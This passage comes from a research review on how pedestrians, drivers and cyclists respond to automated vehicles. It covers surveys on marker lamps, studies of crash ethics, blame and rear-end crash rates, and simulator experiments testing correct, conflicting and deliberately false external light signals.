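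One of the ten said, "It is very easy to cut them off. They will stop," and described merging in front of a "robot car" as an easy choice. Another found it "really fun to play with them" by stepping off the curb at the last second. A cyclist recalled riding slower and slower near a Cruise car that would not overtake, until the car stopped completely. The theme covers descriptions of what people can do as well as what participants did, so the ten may include people who did not report doing these things themselves. The same person could also be cautious one day and playful another.

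All these people recognized the cars without a marker lamp. Their stories show what some people do once they know a car is automated, but not how many more would do the same if ordinary-looking automated cars carried lamps. The remark that playing with the cars had "gotten" fun is only slight evidence that exploitation grows with experience.

*America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a much larger survey of 8,567 American adults, conducted in February and March 2026. Roughly one in five said they would cross more readily in front of a self-driving car than in front of one with a human driver. The share was roughly three times as high among people who had ridden in a self-driving car, about 7% of the population, as among those who had not. Riding in one may teach people that the cars stop, but people who already trust the cars are also more likely to take a ride.

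The question does not distinguish people who would use a crosswalk more confidently from those who would cross against the lights because the car has to brake.

Survey respondents are more pessimistic when asked about other people's behavior. Tennant and colleagues asked whether, if self-driving vehicles drive cautiously, pedestrians will walk in front of them and human drivers will cut in front of them. Clear majorities of the experts expected both. The British public also tended to expect both, more from drivers than from pedestrians, though many gave a neutral answer. This pessimism may arise because people acknowledge bad driving more readily when the driver is someone else, or because they think too badly of other drivers.

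The evidence is less clear on whether drivers themselves intend to be more aggressive. Batur and Pendyala's six attitude statements include the one about crossing on foot but none about cutting in or following too closely. Nordhoff and colleagues describe an earlier study by Harkin and colleagues (2024) in which participants expected to change little except to be more careful. Ten of the 52 interviewees mentioned speeding up to overtake an automated car, but impatience with a slow vehicle would explain this just as well as a wish to exploit the car.

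### What it costs to agree

It is easy for survey respondents to agree that self-driving vehicles must be identifiable. The statement mentions no drawbacks, such as a higher price, glare or an extra lamp to learn, and disagreeing can look like a defense of secrecy. British participants approved of other safeguards just as readily. Of those asked, 91% said companies must be able to explain what their vehicles do, and 82% wanted a vehicle involved in a collision kept off the road until an investigation was complete. The surveys show that people want identification, but not how much they would give up for it. A survey could test this by asking people to choose between a marking and something else they value, such as a cheaper car or fewer lights on the road at night.

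Agreement with a general statement is also a poor guide to acceptance in daily traffic. When Tennant and colleagues asked the British sample whether the technology should be developed, 52% said yes or maybe, but only 26% said they would be comfortable using the roads alongside it, and 55% said they would be uncomfortable. Both the comfortable and the uncomfortable groups included people who wanted automated vehicles to be identifiable. Only 14% of the sample did not agree with identification, so at least 41% (55% minus 14%) must have been uncomfortable and in favor of it, and at least 12% (26% minus 14%) comfortable and in favor.

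More recent surveys suggest that acceptance remains low in the United States. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 24.5% said they would be comfortable driving alongside a self-driving car, and 22% said they would be comfortable walking or cycling near one. AAA's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* found in 2025 that 74% of drivers knew about robotaxis and 53% would not choose to ride in one. However, people who would not ride in a robotaxi may still accept sharing a street with one, and pedestrians in San Francisco cannot choose which cars pass them.

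Survey respondents may be picturing different kinds of vehicle. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a survey of 17 countries, cautions that some respondents may not have understood the differences between driver assistance, partial automation and fully driverless cars. Someone who agrees that self-driving vehicles need marking may be thinking of an empty robotaxi or a Tesla with driver assistance.

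Answers can also change quickly with the news. The Belfer Center reports that in AAA's surveys, the share of Americans afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle fell from 78% to 63% in a year. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. A month later the share had risen to 73%, though few respondents can have had new personal experience with such a vehicle in that time.

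The 86% figure is better evidence about policy than about behavior. It suggests that the public would not much resist a government requirement for marker lamps, at least until people saw the lamps and learned what they cost. The American and Chinese drafts make the lamp optional, which is less than the survey statement called for.

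## What people expect an automated vehicle to do in a crash

Surveys show that many people are uneasy about sharing the road with automated vehicles, but they don't show what people imagine going wrong. Some may think a crash is likely. Others may think a crash is unlikely but expect the car to save its passengers even if that meant hitting a pedestrian, or worry about who would be blamed when nobody was driving. A signal could change one of these beliefs without changing the others. For example, a marker lamp might convince a pedestrian that a car is less likely to hit anyone, but she may still be just as sure that it would put its passengers first.

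Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people saw the same automated car with and without an external signal and then estimated the chance of a crash or predicted whom the car would protect. Nor does anyone seem to have tested a displayed crash policy, such as a sign saying that the car gives priority to pedestrians. The closest evidence is an American survey experiment that measured acceptance and trust and concerned a rule that would require a signal.

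### A required signal and public acceptance

The researchers recruited 1,412 adults to match the US population in age, sex and ethnicity, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group answered questions about self-driving vehicles without imagining a new rule. A second group imagined that NHTSA had required vehicles to display a visual cue whenever they were using self-driving technology. A third imagined that users of the technology had to pass a periodic certification, and the fourth imagined both rules. Participants rated their comfort with allowing the technology on public roads, in their city and on freeways. They also rated their trust in NHTSA as a regulator, in the technology and in other drivers' use of it.

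The effect of the visual cue depended on political affiliation. These are the estimated changes compared with the control group:

| Outcome | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in NHTSA | +0.21 | +0.90 |
| Trust in the technology | −0.27 | −0.03 (could be chance) |
| Acceptance | −0.07 (could be chance) | +0.58 |

The acceptance questions used a five-point scale, so a rise of 0.58 is substantial. However, trust in the technology did not rise in either party. The researchers had predicted that a compulsory cue would work partly as a warning label, like a "student driver" sign, and the fall among Democrats fits this. Republicans seem to have become more accepting because they thought the government was doing its job, not because they thought the cars were safer. That explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the rule but not people's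 trust.

Certification raised acceptance in both parties, and the two rules together raised overall acceptance the most. A government that wants the public to accept automated cars may have better options than a lamp.

Participants judged a rule they had read about, without seeing a lamp or a car. The survey did not distinguish between levels of automation, and the answers about comfort don't show what anyone thought would happen in a crash.

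### How likely people think a crash is

In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 13% of U.S. adults considered fully driverless vehicles the safest option on the roads, down from 18% in 2018 (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). Over the same period, the share who expected such cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%. Asking which vehicle is safest does not measure how likely people think a crash is, and some of the other 87% may consider driverless cars nearly as safe as the option they chose.

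Researchers can ask people directly about the chance of a collision, and the answers can differ from their views on how the car should drive. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, participants imagined riding in an automated car between two other cars and chose its position on the road. When asked where the car should drive, they accepted a small extra risk to themselves for the benefit of others. To check whether participants had understood the risk, the researchers asked another group of 51, drawn from the same participants, where a collision was least likely for them as passengers. This group correctly put the car exactly in the middle. Nobody has used such a question to compare a lit lamp with an unlit one.

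Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024) found in *Autonomy bias* that telling people a car is automated can make it seem slightly less safe to cross in front of, but people can feel less safe at a crosswalk without expecting a crash.

### Whom the car should protect

*Perceived Safety and Comfort of Pedestrian Interactions with Self-driving Vehicles* (Gill and Bigazzi, 2023), a report for Vancouver's transport authority, TransLink, has several comments about self-driving cars on its cover. One commenter asks whether the car will "choose to protect the driver and passengers" however many other people might die. That question is about what the car will do, while most research on the subject is about what it ought to do.

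Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) ran two studies for *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*. In the first, 184 German speakers wore virtual reality headsets and watched a car that could not stop in time. It could veer left or right, and each direction endangered a different group. Participants watched an animation of both outcomes, which ended just before impact, and chose the more acceptable one. Each person watched either a human driver or a self-driving car throughout, as a passenger, an observer or a pedestrian in one of the two groups.

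| Who was in danger | Choice that most people found more acceptable | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller group with children, or a larger group of adults | Endanger the adults | 71% |
| Pedestrians on the sidewalk, or twice as many on the road | Endanger those on the sidewalk | 84% |
| Two people in the car, which would hit a parked van, or two pedestrians | Endanger the people in the car | 99% |
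| Two people in the car, which would go over a cliff, or two pedestrians | Endanger the people in the car | 53% |

The viewpoint changed people's choices only in the cliff scenario, where passengers were less willing than pedestrians or observers to send the car over the edge. Whether a person or a computer was driving made no statistically significant difference in any scenario.

People may still judge the two kinds of driver differently, and a larger study might have found a difference. The 184 participants were spread over eight combinations of driver and viewpoint, with only about 23 in each. If the kind of driver made no difference, gaps at least as large as those observed would still occur between 7% and 10% of the time. That is fairly close to the usual 5% cutoff in all three types of scenario.

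In the second, larger study, 368 people from 24 countries watched five-second animations online in which a car came over a hill toward one to four pedestrians. The car could stay on course, or swerve and endanger one other person, who was either another pedestrian or, in scenes where the car would swerve into a freight train, the car's occupant. The more people stood in the car's path, the more participants preferred it to swerve. They were less willing to accept a swerve onto a sidewalk (76%) than onto another road (88%).

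Again, people judged human drivers and self-driving cars similarly overall, but differed in when they wanted the car to swerve. Participants who saw the scene as a pedestrian in the car's path became clearly more willing to have it hit one bystander once two people were in danger if the car was self-driving, but only once three were if a human was driving. When swerving endangered the occupant, participants from every viewpoint became more willing to accept it from a self-driving car once two pedestrians were at risk. Their views varied more when a human was driving. Observers became clearly more willing only at four pedestrians, while those in the pedestrian's position already tended to favor swerving for one. Kallioinen and colleagues conclude that people judge the two largely alike, but want self-driving cars somewhat more strongly to minimize harm.

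*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* also compared passengers, pedestrians and observers. Viewpoint mattered more in this study and strongly determined what people wanted an automated vehicle to do.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of an external signal. In the virtual reality study, the self-driving car differed from the human-driven one in having a label on the front and no steering wheel, so comparing them mixes the effect of the label with that of the automation. Still, participants knew which kind of driver they were judging. If that knowledge barely changes what they think a car should do in a crash, a marker lamp probably won't change it much either.

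People don't always expect a car to do what they think is right. Kallioinen and colleagues describe research by Bonnefon and colleagues (2016) in which people approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save more lives, but preferred to buy cars that would protect the occupants. A pedestrian who suspects that manufacturers build what customers want could approve of cars that sacrifice their occupants to save more lives and still expect an approaching car to protect its occupants.

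Rules can also lead people to predict that a vehicle will do something other than what they prefer. Under guidelines from a German government ethics commission, those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. Most participants in the virtual reality study preferred to endanger the smaller group on the sidewalk. Someone who shared their preference but knew the guidelines, and expected manufacturers to follow them, would predict that the vehicle would endanger the larger group instead.

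An experiment could measure such predictions by showing people the same car with no signal, with a marker lamp or with a stated crash policy. Researchers would then ask them what they think the car will do in a crash and, separately, what it should do. If only the crash policy changed their predictions, people would have learned from the lamp who was driving, but not whom the car would protect.

### Whom people blame

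After a crash, people tend to judge automated vehicles more harshly than human drivers. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compared reactions to six accidents, each described in two versions that differed only in whether a person or an automated system was driving. In five of them, participants blamed the automated vehicle more and trusted it less. In the sixth, the pattern sharply reversed, and a follow-up experiment linked this to what people believed the vehicle could do.

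People also tend to blame the automation when a person is supposed to supervise it. In a study of crashes in semi-automated cars, participants were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver (Society for Risk Analysis, *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*).

Witnesses who saw a lit marker lamp would know that the automated system was driving, which could move blame from the person in the driver's seat to the manufacturer. Opponents of labels expect people to put some of the blame on the other driver instead, for ignoring a warning. The blame studies did not include a signal, so they can't show how one would change who gets blamed. They also give little evidence of how likely people think a crash is, because someone can expect an automated car to crash less often than a human driver and still blame it more when it does.

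### Cars hit from behind

The researchers who ran the survey experiment also argued for a visual cue on safety grounds. Automated cars are often damaged at the rear, which the researchers took as a sign that human drivers misjudge what these cars will do. They argued that drivers who could recognize an automated car would adjust to it.

Early data seemed to support them. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, compared crash reports from automated test cars in California between 2014 and 2020 with recordings from more than 3,500 drivers whose own cars carried cameras and sensors. Both sources included bumps too minor to report to the police. Other vehicles hit the automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for the human-driven cars.

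Much of this gap came from where the cars drove. In business and industrial areas, the rate for human-driven cars was 7.6. Waymo, which mostly tested in similar suburban surroundings, had a rate of 10.4, and the difference could be due to chance. Cruise, which tested in downtown San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6, but Goodall had no good data on minor crashes in such a dense city to compare this with.

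The clearest difference was in crashes where the car in front had already stopped. Automated cars were hit this way 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 times for human-driven cars in business and industrial areas. When the car in front was moving, the rates were much closer, at 8.4 and 6.5. Goodall infers that if the automated cars' behavior contributed, it was probably more through when and where they stopped than how hard they braked. For instance, an automated car may stop completely before turning right on red while the driver behind expects it to roll through.

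More recent data look better for automated cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver through the end of 2024. It includes only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and excludes freeways. In two-vehicle crashes, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, or 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 40% lower, but with so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher than that of human drivers.

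The two studies don't necessarily conflict. About 80% of the front-to-rear crashes Teoh and colleagues examined across all companies were too minor to be reportable, so Waymo's cars may still receive more light bumps than human-driven cars.

The newer data also show how automated cars can gain a reputation for attracting rear-end crashes without having more of them. Waymo's cars were hit from behind in 20% of their reportable crashes, compared with 11% for human drivers. Waymo's share was higher because its cars had so few crashes of other kinds. Someone who reads a list of robotaxi crashes will see many rear-end crashes, but not how many miles the cars drove.

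A label could prevent some of these crashes if it led the following driver to expect a full stop or leave more room. At 50 km/h, an extra half-second of following time adds about 7 meters to the gap. But a driver who is looking at a phone will miss the label as well as the brake lights, and many drivers can already recognize Waymo's cars without a label. When NHTSA commissioned a road experiment on how drivers behave near a car labelled as self-driving, it considered the effects of such labels unknown.

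Researchers would need a long time to learn from crash records alone whether a lamp prevents rear-end crashes. If a lamp prevented a fifth of the reportable rear-end crashes in the Waymo data, they would need about 1.4 billion miles from cars with the lamp, and as many from cars without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

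## Simulator and video experiments with correct signals

Simulators let researchers study how people respond to signals despite the shortage of crashes. A virtual car can approach the same person dozens of times in an hour, with its signal on or off as the researchers choose, and nobody gets hurt if the person misjudges it. In most of these experiments the signal always matches what the car does, so they show how people respond to a signal that works perfectly.

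### A trial from start to finish

In *You'll Never Walk Alone*, Alam, Dey and colleagues (2025) ran a fairly typical experiment with 50 people in virtual reality headsets. The researchers told participants that the approaching car was fully automated and asked them to imagine that they wanted to cross in front of it. After two practice trials, each participant completed 40 more in random order.

Each trial starts with the participant standing at the edge of a straight residential street with no crosswalk or traffic light. A motionless, computer-generated pedestrian stands 2 to 10 meters away on the same sidewalk. The car approaches from the far end of the street at 50 km/h. In half of the trials it drives past without slowing, and in the other half it starts to brake 43 meters before the first person in its path and stops three meters short of that person about six seconds later.

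The signal is a cyan light bar on the front bumper. In half of the trials it stays dark. In the other half it glows steadily as the car approaches, and if the car yields, the light starts sweeping inward when the car begins to brake and continues until the car pulls away.

The participant holds down a trigger whenever crossing feels unsafe and releases it whenever crossing feels safe. A computer records the pressure on the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the direction of the participant's head 50 times a second. After the trial, the participant uses sliders to rate how much the other pedestrian's behavior and distance influenced the decision to cross, and how well they understood the car's intention. The experiment measures willingness to cross rather than actual crossing, because nobody steps into the road.

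### Braking and the signal compared

Alam and colleagues measured felt risk by averaging the trigger pressure over each trial. Because the average includes seconds when the car is still far away, even a car that never slowed scored only 37.7 out of 100. A car that yielded scored 27.0. Switching on the signal lowered the score from 34.2 to 30.6, so braking lowered it about three times as much as the signal did.

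That comparison understates the signal's effect. Half of the trials behind its average involved a car that was not going to stop, and Alam and colleagues report that the signal had little effect in those trials. If it had none, the whole difference came from the trials in which the car braked, and the signal lowered felt risk in those trials by about 7 points. Braking without a signal would also have lowered it by about 7, from 38 to 31. So a light that confirms braking may reassure people about as much as the braking does. The experiment can't show what the sweeping light would do by itself, because the light never appeared on a car that kept going.

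The signal affected how well people said they understood the car far more than yielding did. They rated their understanding at 79 out of 100 with the signal and 57 without it, compared with 69 when the car yielded and 67 when it did not. Yielding mattered more than the signal when people were asked whether it felt safe to cross, so a researcher's conclusion about which matters more depends on the question asked.

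When the car drove on, the bar showed only its steady cyan light, much as a marker lamp would. This made little difference to how much risk participants felt. The result is weak evidence about marker lamps, however, because participants already knew from the researchers that the car was automated and learned nothing new from the steady light.

In written comments afterwards, 14 of 49 participants said they had watched the car's movement to work out what it would do, and 11 said the light was helpful. One wrote that the lights had helped them decide "way in advance," although the sweeping pattern began only when the car started to brake. The light may have drawn attention to the braking before the change in speed was easy to see.

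The second pedestrian affected participants' ratings more than their use of the trigger. Participants rated the influence of this person's behavior at 34 out of 100 when the person was in view and 9 when the person stood behind them, but felt risk differed by only one point. When the car yielded, felt risk was slightly lower with the other person in view (26 against 28). This may have been due to the car's stopping distance rather than the other person's presence. The car always stopped for whoever stood first in its path, so it stopped farther from the participant when the other pedestrian was in front.

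### Signals at a zebra crossing

Alam and colleagues left out crosswalks so that nobody would assume they had the right of way. *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles* (Madigan, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which reports an earlier experiment, included a zebra crossing in half of the trials, so we can compare the signal with a painted crossing as well as with the car's movement.

Thirty-eight participants walked across a virtual road in a University of Leeds room whose walls displayed a crossroads. A single car approached at 25 mph (40 km/h), either from the right or from the road opposite, and always stopped at the junction line. It then either moved off immediately or, if it was yielding, crept forward for four seconds, stopped again and waited for the pedestrian. Real drivers often creep like this at junctions, which leaves pedestrians unsure whether the car is giving way or setting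 off. In half of the yielding trials, a cyan band around the windshield pulsed slowly from the moment the car began to creep. The researchers did not tell participants what the band meant.

Participants crossed before the car in 77% of the trials where it yielded and 26% of those where it didn't. Crossing before a car that didn't yield was not necessarily reckless, because the car started from a standstill and took more than four seconds to reach the crossing point, long enough to walk across a single lane.

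When the car yielded, people started to cross after an average of 6.1 seconds with a zebra crossing and 8.9 seconds without one. The light band made less difference, as people started after 7.2 seconds with it and 7.8 seconds without it.

Where there was a zebra crossing, the light band had no detectable effect on when people started to cross. If it truly had none, the average saving of 0.6 seconds came entirely from the trials without a zebra crossing, where people would have started about 1.2 seconds earlier with the light. In those trials, the light also led more people to cross while the car was still creeping forward. It helped most when neither the road markings nor the car's movement made clear who would go first.

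The zebra crossing also made people bolder in front of cars that were not going to yield. With the stripes, 33% of crossings in these trials began while the car was still slowing down for the junction, compared with 11% without them. The light band could not have caused this, because it never came on in these trials.

In interviews with 31 of the participants, 18 said they had used the car's speed to decide, 13 its turn signal, 12 the zebra crossing, 11 whether the car had stopped, and only six the light band. Ten were completely unsure what the light band meant, even after seeing it in a dozen trials. Another ten thought it meant they should go, which is a riskier reading than "the car is yielding" because a car can't determine whether the rest of the road is clear.

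In a questionnaire, 18 participants said the light had influenced them and 19 said it had not. Those who said yes set off sooner when the light was on, while it made no detectable difference to the others. So the modest average effect seems to combine a group that used the signal with a group that ignored it.

### A signal for not stopping

The Leeds light band lit up only when the car was yielding, so a dark band was not a clear warning that the car would not yield. In *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers at the University of Minho in Portugal used a light signal for both yielding and not yielding. They told 41 participants beforehand that a steady cyan light meant the car was yielding and a flashing one meant it was not.

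Each participant stood in front of a virtual crosswalk as an ordinary car approached, followed two to four seconds later by an automated one. Participants pressed a button if they thought it was safe to cross between the two cars, which traveled at 35 to 50 km/h. The automated car's light came on 35 meters from the pedestrian, and if the car was going to yield, it started braking at 25 meters. The light therefore gave 0.7 to 1 second of warning before the car braked. Pressing the button too late caused a virtual crash with sound, and an occasional speeding car reminded participants to be careful. Each person completed 144 trials, and in half of them the automated car showed no signal.

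People crossed sooner when the light indicated that the car was yielding and later when it indicated that the car would not stop. The signal therefore helped them tell cars that would yield from cars that would not, rather than simply making them bolder. The researchers had predicted that people would decide to cross sooner with either message, because both reduce uncertainty.

Even so, perceived safety did not increase. This may be because half of the messages were warnings, which can protect people without making them feel safer. Safety ratings alone would have shown no effect of the signal.

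The Portuguese participants pressed a button, which is easier than crossing a street, and they could not hurry, hesitate halfway or turn back, as people often do in traffic. The Leeds participants could do these things, but they never met a car that signalled it would keep driving.

### Imagining the encounter

People who only imagine a signal are more enthusiastic about it. Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*, surveyed 153 people online. Participants read about a fully automated car approaching a zebra crossing without traffic lights and chose what they would do. They then saw a picture and description of a signal and answered the same question about a car that had it. The signal combined a text display, a pedestrian symbol, an outward-facing speedometer, a label identifying the car as automated, and a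 loudspeaker.

About 80% said they felt safer with the signal, 5% felt the same and 15% felt less safe. Three-quarters trusted the car more and 20% trusted it less. Most (84%) found the car's intention easier to understand, but 12% found it harder. The survey does not establish why a minority reacted badly, though many participants complained that the display was cluttered.

When asked what they would prefer in future, 88% of participants wanted the car to have a signal, but only 80% had felt safer with it. At least 8% therefore wanted a signal even though this one had not made them feel safer. They may have valued the information for its own sake, or wanted a better-designed signal.

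The signal changed what people planned to do less than how they felt. The share who would wait for the car to stop and then cross in front of it fell from 41% without the signal to 30% with it. The share who would cross once they were sure the car had detected them rose from 22% to 28%. The share who would cross as soon as they saw the car rose from 0.7% to 8.5%, or from one person to 13. These people would step out before the car's movement showed that it was going to stop, which would save them a few seconds but leave them little time to react if the signal failed.

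All participants answered the question without the signal before the one with it. Just before the second question, they read an explanation of what the device was for, so many could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. They ranked the text display as the most necessary source of information, above the car's own movement. By contrast, the Leeds participants, who had to walk across a virtual road, mentioned speed three times as often as the light band.

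### Pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Most simulator studies cover only pedestrians. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) had the same 40 people take part as pedestrians, drivers and cyclists, wearing a virtual reality headset in each role. Pedestrians walked across a space of about seven by two meters, drivers used a steering wheel and pedals, and cyclists pedaled a stationary bicycle while a fan blew air at them.

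The automated car had a cyan light band on all four sides, which pulsed slowly when the car was yielding. Each role had its own scene:

| Role | Scene | What the automated car did |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | A two-lane road, with automated and ordinary cars in the near lane and only ordinary cars in the far lane | Stopped in the near lane |
| Driver | A left turn at a junction without signs or lights, where three cars each had to wait for another | Let the participant go first |
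| Cyclist | A bicycle path beside a road from which automated cars turned right, across the path | Waited for the participant, who had the right of way |

The researchers ran each scene without distractions, with people standing at the roadside, and with someone crossing the participant's path. They ran each of these versions with and without the light band, for a total of 18 trials per person. Each trial lasted under half a minute, and participants filled in a questionnaire after each one.

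The light band improved the ratings in all three roles. These are the averages across roles and distractions:

| Rating | Scale | Without light band | With light band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | −3 to +3 | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust | 1 to 5 | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Understanding of the car | 1 to 5 | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Mental demand | 1 to 20 | 10.24 | 7.81 |

Cyclists felt less safe than pedestrians or drivers overall. Colley and colleagues suggest that this is because cyclists move faster than pedestrians, need more room to brake and have no car body around them. Participants also said that the simulated bicycle braked too slowly. But the researchers found no sign that the band raised perceived safety or trust more in one role than another, and conclude that a single design could serve everyone.

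Behavior with the light band differed between roles. Drivers entered the junction after 13.8 seconds with the band and 15.1 seconds without it, while cyclists reached it after 20.2 seconds with the band and 18.8 seconds without it. The band made no detectable difference to when pedestrians stepped into the road. The case for a single design therefore depends on how people felt rather than on how quickly they acted.

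The drivers' result fits the earlier finding from Leeds. The drivers were at a junction where the traffic rules gave nobody a clear right to go first, and a light could resolve that deadlock.

The cyclists' delay is harder to explain. With the band present, they looked at the automated cars more in two of the three distraction conditions, whereas pedestrians and drivers divided their attention in much the same way with or without it. The light's late timing may also have delayed the cyclists, since someone who waits for a late light sets off after someone who watches the car slow down. Some participants complained that the light came on only at the last second, and Colley and colleagues recommend an additional signal three to five seconds before the car arrives.

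Pedestrians may have had little chance to use the light. They stepped into the road after an average of 13 to 18 seconds, depending on the distraction, but the researchers had programmed the car to stop for them only after 18 seconds. If both times count from the start of the scene, many pedestrians went through a gap in the traffic before any car signaled to them. In that case, the design of the scene partly explains why the light did not affect when pedestrians crossed, and the result is weak evidence of what the light can do.

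It is also unclear how much participants knew about the light. Colley and colleagues write that they did not explain its meaning, because they wanted to test whether it was intuitive. However, their appendix includes instructions to participants that the light strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. If participants read this, the experiment tested a signal they had already learned. The instructions for the other trials stated that the cars would not communicate through a display, which could have lowered the ratings by drawing attention to the missing display.

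The most serious limitation is that the automated car yielded in every trial. Trusting it was always right, so the higher trust and safety ratings do not show that the band helped anyone tell whether a car would stop. All the participants were between 21 and 30, and three-quarters were students, so they may have learned a new signal more easily than older people would.

### What drivers could learn from a marker lamp

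The experiment by Colley and colleagues provides little evidence about what drivers do when they simply know that another car is automated. The car with the light band also had a small lamp near its rearview mirror to identify it as automated, and the researchers don't report comparing it with a car that drove the same way but looked ordinary. Such a comparison would isolate the effect of a status signal.

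How much drivers would gain from a marker lamp depends partly on whether they can already recognize automation from the way a car moves. If automated lane changes look the same as manual ones, drivers could learn something from the lamp that they could not see for themselves. But they would have less reason to care, because they could respond the same way whoever was in control. Automated and manual stops may differ more, judging by the Californian crash reports that Goodall analyzed.

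### Correct signals in two lanes

A signal that is accurate about one car can still mislead a pedestrian who also has to cross in front of other cars. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tested this in virtual reality with 45 people aged 20 to 28, using a headset that tracked their eyes. Participants had to cross two lanes of automated cars traveling at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. In every trial, the cars in only one lane yielded.

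Each car had either no display, a display telling the pedestrian what to do ("Walk" or "Stop"), or a display describing what the car was doing ("Braking" or "Driving"). The researchers tested every combination of these three options across the two lanes. They measured how long people waited before crossing and the safety margin, which is the time between a pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car reaching that point. They counted a margin of less than 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

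| Cars with a display | Average wait before crossing | Average safety margin in the near lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Near lane only | 7.6 to 8.9 seconds | 1.7 to 1.8 seconds |
| Far lane only | 9.1 to 9.5 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Both lanes | 13.4 to 15.0 seconds | 1.2 to 1.9 seconds |

A display in one lane made people cross sooner, as in most experiments with a single car. Displays in both lanes made them wait longer than they did with no displays, and they rated the task as more demanding. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra mental effort of reading several signals. But one lane was always yielding and the other was not, so pedestrians saw "Walk" in one lane and "Stop" in the other, which is also a good reason to wait.

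Despite the longer wait, every arrangement of displays reduced the safety margin in the near lane. The smallest average margin, 1.2 seconds, occurred when displays on near-lane cars showed what the car was doing and displays on far-lane cars gave instructions. These averages include cars that were yielding, which are less dangerous to walk close in front of than cars that are not. The results are still evidence against the idea that a correct signal always makes crossing safer.

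The researchers also looked for participants who took a signal from a yielding car in one lane to apply to the whole road. They counted participants as misled if, after the signal, they spent unusually little time both looking at and waiting for the non-yielding cars in the other lane. They set the cutoffs using trials in which the yielding cars had no display. This definition could include a few people who had simply judged the traffic quickly and well.

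When only the far lane had displays, "Walk" misled 53% of participants, compared with 11% for "Braking." The cars in the near lane, which people had to pass first, were not stopping. When only the near lane had displays, "Walk" misled 42% into paying too little attention to the far lane, compared with 16% for "Braking." "Walk" is an instruction that does not specify a lane, while "Braking" describes one car, so people still have to check the others.

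Adding displays to cars in the far lane sometimes corrected the mistake. With "Walk" in the near lane, the share of people misled fell from 42% to 4%, but with "Braking" in the near lane, it rose from 16% to about 30%. No single rule, such as putting a display on every car or on as few cars as possible, worked best in every case.

Participants nevertheless rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions. They also crossed soonest with an instruction in the near lane. Measuring only satisfaction and how soon people crossed would therefore have made the instructions look better, even though they misled more people when one lane had displays. People who reported more trust in automated cars or in their signals had more serious conflicts in the near lane, while those who reported understanding the signals better had fewer.

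## Experiments with wrong, missing and repeated signals

Researchers who study overtrust have to make the signal fail, because participants can't rely too much on a signal that is always right. They usually let participants get used to a light that correctly shows when a car will yield, then turn it on for a car that keeps going and see who steps into the road.

### A false light after 18 correct ones

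In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues tested 60 students and university employees aged 18 to 35. Participants walked freely in a projection room at the University of Leeds, facing a virtual one-lane road. An automated car came around a blind corner at 48 km/h and either drove past or stopped three meters short of them. A white light band around the car usually pulsed when it yielded. The researchers had made the band brighter because some people overlooked it in pilot tests.

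The consent form stated that a lit light band meant the car was yielding. Each participant then encountered the car 50 times. In the first 36 encounters, the car yielded 18 times with the band lit and six times with it off, and drove on 12 times with it off. In the 37th, the band lit up when the car was 38 meters away, but the car kept its speed and passed the participant just under three seconds later. Twelve normal encounters followed before a second failure in the 50th.

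At the first failure, 19 of the 53 people in the analysis (36%) were on the road when the car passed. Only four had been on the road when an unlit car drove past in the earlier encounters. Almost everyone had walked to the curb and stopped, and about a third then set off as soon as the light came on. Some noticed in time that the car wasn't slowing and stepped back. Not everyone on the road was hit, because the car was narrower than the lane. *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!* (Kaleefathullah, 2020), a master's thesis on the same experiment, reports that about 30% of participants collided with the car.

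The researchers excluded seven other people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that weren't stopping, because nobody would do this in real traffic. A virtual car can't hurt anyone, which may have made other participants bolder too.

After each encounter, participants rated their trust and the risk from 1 to 10. At the two failures, average trust was between 1.6 and 2.4, and average risk between 7.8 and 8.9. The ratings rebounded as soon as the light worked again, but over the next 12 encounters, people stepped out later in front of lit cars than in the 12 before the failure. Trust also stayed lower, though for half of the participants this difference could be due to chance.

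For one group, the light normally came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the other, a second after. People with the early light crossed sooner, so the researchers expected more of them to be on the road at the first failure. The proportions were similar, at 10 of 28 people with the early light and nine of 25 with the late one. At the second failure, nobody with the early light was on the road, compared with five people with the late light. Kaleefathullah and colleagues speculate that the early light had given people time to check whether the car was slowing. With the late light, anyone who stopped to check lost most of the time the light could save.

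Most people therefore learned to be careful after one failure, at least for the rest of the roughly hour-long experiment. On a real street, the first failure could kill someone.

However, the virtual car never braked for a person on the road, so the experiment represents a car that shows the wrong light and also fails to react to the pedestrian. A real car that detected someone stepping out when the light came on could often avoid them by braking hard.

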